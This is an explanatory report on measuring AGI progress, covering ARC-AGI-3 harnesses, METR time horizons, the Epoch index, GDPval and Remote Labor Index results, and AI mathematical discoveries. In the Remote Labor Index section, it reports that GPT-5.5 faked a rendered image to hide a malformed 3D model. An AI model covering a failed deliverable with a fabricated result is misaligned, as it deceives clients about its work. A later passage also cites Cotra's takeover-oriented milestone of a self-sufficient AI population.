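Scores depend on the number of moves. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it and takes roughly the median number of moves, *h*. If the AI completes the level in *a* moves, then

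level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* / *a* can count as at most 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The final score is an average over all the games.

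People who failed a level don't affect its baseline, so a score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as the people who succeeded. Many of the human testers would have scored well below 100%.

At launch, the best of the four leading models the foundation tested scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

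| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and acknowledged that it was wrong. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

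Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The scoring formula does not reflect this difference because it counts only moves in the game, not the model's thinking between them.

### Was it the model or the harness?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning under the standard harness. Constantin adds that the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% uses scores from different harnesses.

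Both points are right, but the title overstates the case. OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. Fixing both raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, so Sol remained far behind Astra even with similar help. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol under the standard harness alone, so the model mattered as well as its memory.

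The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people don't forget their train of thought after each move. It gives a model memory within a game but doesn't let it learn from one session to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both.

Harnesses that people design specifically for these games add what Chollet would call the engineers' prior knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan their moves. Their 99% is for the public games, on which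 the foundation showed that a harness could score 100% by replaying human moves. The result shows that existing models could do far more than the official scores suggested, but not that the method would work as well on hidden games.

The December competition did use hidden games, and the winning team scored 72.56% with software that ran without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model on a single graphics processor. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices in design and training, not to any one idea. The score therefore reflects a good deal of human ingenuity and is not evidence that the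 underlying model could do as well unaided.

Methods that hardly resemble general intelligence can still score some points on the older versions of ARC-AGI. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles with a program search that uses no neural network and costs $0.000035 per puzzle. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Neither system can hold a conversation, but both are arguably closer to what Chollet wanted to measure than a frontier model is, because they got their scores from very little data.

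*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3's games depends on perception, not planning. If so, low scores partly reflected the difficulty of seeing a picture in thousands of numbers. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness succeeded without changing the format. But that harness let the model process the grids with its own code, which may have made them easier to read, so the result doesn't settle the question.

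### What a perfect score leaves open

Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts the experience a system gains during a game, but not what it gained in training. The foundation tries to make that training irrelevant by keeping the scored games secret and unlike the public ones. If this works, a high score shows that a system can learn something new in few moves. The score shows less if a developer has trained the model on enough home-made games of the same general kind, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether this has happened. Either way, a high score doesn't show that the system needs as little total experience as a person to become so adaptable.

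The games are also simpler than most of life. Their rules never change, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize gave these as reasons for not calling Astra AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knew how robust this ability was. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and better results where a computer can check the answer.

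Critics suspect that no result would satisfy Chollet. A commenter in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that Chollet would say companies had gamed ARC-AGI-3 and then release ARC-AGI-4, and worried that this could go on for 25 years. The foundation does plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but it welcomed Astra's result as a milestone rather than dismissing it as gamed.

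The foundation replies that the series measures the gap between AI and people, so the tests must change as that gap changes. It has not changed its definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It also never claimed that solving ARC-AGI-3 would be enough to show AGI. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued that a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. By that argument, failing the games is evidence against AGI, but solving them does not prove it.

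This is consistent, but it limits how useful the series is to a forecaster. The difficulty of designing each new version may be more informative. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Frontier models took about five years to master the first version, little more than one to master the second and less than six months to master the third. ARC-AGI-4 will focus on inventing new ideas, which most people do not find easy. If its designers have to use tasks that ordinary people also fail, it will be a different kind of test, which would suggest that they are running out of tasks that people find easy and AI does not.

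## Can progress be put on one scale, such as task length or a combined score?

Scores on ARC-AGI don't form one long trend, because the best models' scores fell to almost zero with each new version. Forecasters would rather have a single scale that covers GPT-2 from 2019, the latest models and perhaps AGI itself. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has built one from the length of tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has built another by combining many benchmark scores into one number.

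### Experts with a time limit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, suggested in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) that AGI is a matter of degree. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. (Ajeya Cotra had used a related idea, horizon length, in a 2020 report on AI timelines.)

| Time the expert gets | Examples of tasks |
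|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects in pictures; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short passage; looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting exams; writing short articles; diagnosing patients |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals; developing new apps; reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | founding a startup; writing an operating system; making scientific discoveries |
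| 1 year | basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the expert, not to the AI. The list stops at a year because people can usually divide longer projects into parts.

Ngo expected length to matter for several reasons. Even people find it hard to stay coherent over a long project. The longer a task goes on, the further a language model gets from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more compute and calendar time. In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. Ngo's "very haphazard" guess was that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, which would mean systems could work coherently over several days by around 2029 or 2030.

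One commenter objected that the kind of work in a month-long task matters more than its length. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, but the first is mostly reading, while the second requires building up a set of concepts that nobody has had before. The commenter thought language models would never manage the second. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than one would otherwise think. METR's data are relevant to that prediction.

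### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. They measured it as follows:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, which takes about eight hours.
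2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
3. They had each AI attempt every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve to the AI's results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom and the chance of success up the side.
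5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

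Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 8 hours. That is a factor of about five, which makes it about 1.6 hours. By the same arithmetic, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and its 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes.

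Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the time the AI can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of around two hours, roughly GPT-5's horizon in the original suite, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. About a third of those tasks would therefore probably stay out of reach however often GPT-5 tried, whereas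 five tries would almost guarantee a success if every attempt were an independent coin toss.

The horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. The professionals METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. When Kwa and colleagues used some real fixes to METR's own software as tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The AI's results matched what the contractors' times predicted, not the maintainers'. So a two-hour horizon means two hours of a newcomer's work, which someone who already knows the project might finish in ten or twenty minutes.

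### The trend speeds up

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and in a later version of the paper they estimated 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate. Progress already seemed faster from 2024 onwards, but they had few models to judge by.

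METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and estimated that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Part of the difference from earlier estimates came from the change in tasks, since the old suite had given 165 days for the same period.

The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. These are some of METR's figures from the expanded suite, with the one for Claude Opus 4.6 as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it:

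| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was labelling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

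METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), introduced a new suite that includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace.

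METR cannot easily time people on tasks this long, so the top of the scale depends heavily on estimates of how long people would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. If the times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the attempts at which people failed, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for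 that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's approach doesn't need anyone to time people. It takes the scores that models have already earned on many benchmarks and looks for a single set of numbers that would explain them all. Each model gets one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point:

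score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Models at 180 and 190 would both score over 99%, so the benchmark could not distinguish between them.

A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, so models tested on only one of the two can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, calls this stitching benchmarks together. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can continue the trend.

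*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. According to an Epoch data insight from September, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the nine and a half weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 would have brought two to three points, not five. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but the gap fits other signs of acceleration.

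The method works because benchmark scores are highly correlated, even between subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, like the *g* that psychologists find in people, or AI companies may make sure that each new model improves in every area that people test, for instance by buying training data for each area. The difference matters to forecasters. If models have a general ability, a rising index is evidence that they are also getting better at things nobody has tested, but it is little evidence of that if companies are targeting the tested areas.

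### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps like these. We can usually tell that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If so, a chart can't show whether AI is improving exponentially or leveling off, because the shape of the curve depends on the units.

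METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while Epoch AI's index has mostly risen in a straight line. Both could reflect the same progress, since Epoch AI found that its index was highly correlated with the logarithm of the time horizon until METR's task suite saturated. The claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore depends partly on measuring progress in hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the horizon is equally hard. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models with a more flexible curve, which estimates from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. The assumption held fairly well over most of the range, but tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore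 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This means that a forecaster shouldn't read much into a jump over a short stretch of the scale, but it doesn't refute the trend, which covers a far wider range than 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no particular reason why tasks that take weeks or months should continue the pattern of tasks that take hours. The next stretch could be unusually easy or hard, and nobody will know until METR has tasks of that length and models that fail some of them.

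### From software to other work

Ngo's scale covered most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's tasks come from software and related fields, where a program can check the answer. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with horizons of different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

A gap between fields matters less than it seems if their trends are similar. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, that field is between six and seven doublings behind. That is only about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and nearly four years if they double every seven months. Kwa and colleagues found some support for similar trends when they rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models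 did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

In some fields, though, the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI can do it, so a time horizon means little there. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found this for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI fails at some spatial puzzles people solve very quickly, yet quickly does other things that would take people extremely long. This supports the commenter who told Ngo that the kind of work matters more than how long it takes.

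METR's November update also tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the result. Nobody yet knows whether models' judgment is improving at the same rate as their software skills but some years behind, or improving more slowly. A few more rounds of the same tests would help settle this.

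Even one model's time horizon depends on how the model is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its horizon on those tasks was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a week on METR's tasks, where it could write out its reasoning and use tools.

### Extrapolating the trend

Suppose that GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when it came out in September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or about two doublings away. AI would reach a one-month horizon around April 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or around November 2027 at the old pace of seven months. A working year of 2,000 hours would follow in May 2028 or December 2029. If the 40-hour figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates at the faster pace would move by only about four months, so an error in the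 horizon matters much less than an error in the doubling time.

Past extrapolations have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, though they said it could come in late 2026 or 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and by autumn Astra's was about 40. The researchers who tested Astra without written reasoning had used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons under that condition would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached that within months.

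*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budget, but not once it was a large part. METR's November figure shows no slowdown, but the period covered by the prediction lasts another year.

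The argument for further acceleration is that AI now helps to build AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Part of the evidence is Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if such acceleration compounds. But outsiders can't properly check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lewis's objection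 also applies, since "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index is worth the same now as in 2024.

### Where would AGI be on the scale?

Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their milestone partly because Ngo's 1-month AGI would outperform people at tasks such as founding companies and making discoveries. They also observed that new employees often become useful after about a month, once they have enough context. But they cautioned that a system with a one-month horizon on software tasks is not a 1-month AGI. Ngo's standard requires beating most experts at most cognitive tasks, while a system meets METR's by succeeding half the time in one family of tasks.

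Succeeding half the time is a higher standard than it sounds. In the original study, professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks that took a minute or more, so it would be odd to require 99% from a machine before saying it matches them. But an employee who fails at a week-long task usually notices, asks for help and tries again, and a single pass or fail doesn't capture that.

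A fixed length may be the wrong kind of threshold. Kwa and colleagues mention that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. If a system could do whatever people can do, however long it took them, its success rate might never fall below half, and there would be no task length at which it crossed that mark. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so a forecaster who uses it to date AGI has to pick a length that seems long enough or expect the trend to bend sharply upwards. Ngo's year is a reasonable choice because people can divide most longer projects into parts, but METR is still far from having a set of year-long tasks.

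The Epoch index is even harder to use this way, because its points don't correspond to anything outside the index, such as the performance of a typical person or an expert. If AGI were defined as a score of 200, a model would reach it in a little under two years, starting from 174 and rising 14 points a year, but the choice of 200 would be arbitrary. As with the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, a high total could also hide a complete lack of long-term memory.

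## Should real work and discoveries be the test instead?

An employer can't conclude anything definite from a rise from 169 to 174 on Epoch's index. A finding that an AI can prepare a price quote as well as an experienced account manager is easier to interpret. Results like that also bear directly on definitions of AGI such as OpenAI's, which refers to economically valuable work. It is also harder to do real work through shortcuts than to pass a test that way. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 without the memory or reliability that a practising lawyer needs.

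### Professional tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). A typical task comes with reference files and takes an expert seven hours. A different expert in the same occupation then ranks the AI's work against a professional's without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models overused dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

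On this measure, two equally good workers would each score a little over 50%, because both get credit for ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, at 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects. The researchers bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap ones, accounting for only 1.2% of what clients had paid for the full set.

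| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score found for 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals about five times out of six on GDPval and one time in sixteen on the index. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, thought project length partly explained the gap. But Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success on the index does not fall as human completion time rises, so time horizons don't work as a measure there. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval specifies its tasks more fully than real clients do. That can't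 explain much of the gap either, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that every project brief on the index, with its files, contained enough information to finish the job.

The kind of output probably matters most. GDPval mainly asks for text and office documents, which language models are good at. In the index, an AI often has to make something that looks or sounds right and check it in specialist software. In the 2025 evaluations, 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and one agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. When a client wanted renders of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake a good picture of it.

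Neither score measures the share of remote work that AI can do. The index leaves out back-end programming, which AI is strong at, because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web viewer. It also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, where AI may be weak. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, and models do worse on it when they get less context.

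The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came partly from better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project, while Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more time and better software than the first agents, so much of the improvement seems to come from the models. Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher top score of 16.1% in July. With only 240 projects, the margin of error on 15.8% is about five points either way.

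Even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that both benchmarks give the AI a single, self-contained request, whereas employees have to find out what people want, respond to feedback and keep the company's policies in mind. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to shift people's work toward delegating and checking, as has already happened in programming.

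### What would settle a forecast?

Forecasters who want a date for AGI need conditions that someone can check. Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, has two questions that people often quote for this purpose. One is when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI, and the other is when they will announce a "general" one. In both, a single system must meet every condition and be able to do things such as explain its answers.

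| Condition | Has a system met it? |
|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | |
| Pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Nearly: in a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats, but that was not the prize's own test |
| Score 90% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun or blank refers to | Yes, by 2022, with specially trained language models |
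| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 reached the score in 2023, but the limit on training data is almost impossible to verify |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No general system seems to have shown this publicly |
| **General AI** | |
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, and judges who are trying to catch it out | Apparently not |
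| Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hardware | Apparently not |
| Average 90% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, with at least 75% in every subject | OpenAI's o1 reached the average in 2024; the minimum is harder to judge because the answer key has many errors in some subjects |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach of current models, but developers rarely report it |

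AI systems met most of the exam-like conditions years ago, at least in substance. The remaining conditions require a robot, a real-time game or an elaborate experiment with human judges. AI companies have little reason to run such tests, so the questions could stay open even after a system could pass. The model Ferrari condition also makes the harder question partly a forecast about robotics, while Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI.

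In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the term AGI is too easy to water down, and proposed watching for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These AIs would depend on physical work, at first running robots to repair power plants and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages and survive disasters.

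Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since people might keep running the power plants themselves. Cotra considers this a strength, because she expects AI companies to race to automate their own supply chain once they can, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her. The milestone suits her purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world. It is less useful as an early warning, since someone waiting for it would ignore nearly everything AI could do before then.

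Steve Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, looked for earlier signs. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. In Newman's slow scenario, AI becomes superb at neatly packaged problems with clear answers, but these are only part of anyone's job, and by 2035 the world is not drastically different. In the fast scenario AI also masters messy work and speeds up its own development. Newman expected the following signs if the fast scenario were true:

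- Reasoning keeps improving and extends to questions without a clear right answer.
- AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat window, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's scattered files.
- Systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- Many people use agents that pursue goals for hours in open settings such as the internet.
- Users find ever longer tasks worth the wait and the cost.
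- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts because AI adapts to a workplace, as a new employee would.
- Larger models still bring broad improvements.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one fundamental breakthrough arrives each year, preferably in continuous learning or in using knowledge outside the model.

If AGI were a few years away, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and nearly all in 2026. The evidence for better reasoning and longer tasks is strong. It is weaker for work that depends on judgment. METR's staff, for example, found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Epoch AI's polling also showed in August 2026 that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. The pace fits the fast scenario in the areas that are easiest to measure, but the slow scenario also included good results there, so progress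 on the messier items on Newman's list would better distinguish the two.

### Discoveries

Newman also proposed in 2023 that new theorems, scientific discoveries or engineering designs should count as a milestone if they were good enough for a competitive journal or a commercial product. Newman excluded flukes, results published only because an AI produced them, and the work of specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. One success would be modest evidence of creativity, and a growing number across many fields would be much stronger evidence.

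General-purpose models have now passed the mathematical part of this test. Number theorists had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes by improving a term that had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published the proofs of both results.

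A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, so these results are excellent evidence against the idea that AI only repeats its training data. Both results are bounds on the gaps between primes. Proving a bound takes a general argument, which one might expect to be harder for a computer than searching for a single counterexample.

Discoveries are much weaker evidence of generality. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a model can try thousands of approaches at little risk. A list of successes also leaves out how many attempts failed and how much people helped. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, but clients would have rejected its work on five out of six freelance projects. Hardly any people could solve a famous open problem, so an AI's failure to solve one wouldn't count against the claim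 that it matches people.

It is also unclear whether the proofs contain new kinds of ideas. In August, Epoch AI had the impression from mathematicians that AI's insights so far were all of a kind people regularly have. OpenAI announced the prime-gap results about three weeks later, so that impression may be out of date.

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for new ideas by seeing whether a system trained on the knowledge of 1911 can derive general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, but its ingredients existed by 1911. Physicists had special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had noticed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A correct theory would account for that drift, which graders could check objectively.

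The test would be difficult to run fairly. A reprint with a modern introduction could leak the answer into the training data. The surviving text from before 1911 is also a tiny part of what developers train on today, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. Asking "how can gravity be made consistent with special relativity?" would give away one of Einstein's achievements, identifying this as the problem to work on. A clean success would be remarkable evidence of scientific creativity, but only from one discovery in one field.

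### AI's share of AI research

Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that people outside the leading companies could see it. This speedup matters to forecasters because it affects the dates of all later advances. If AI makes research faster, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research again.

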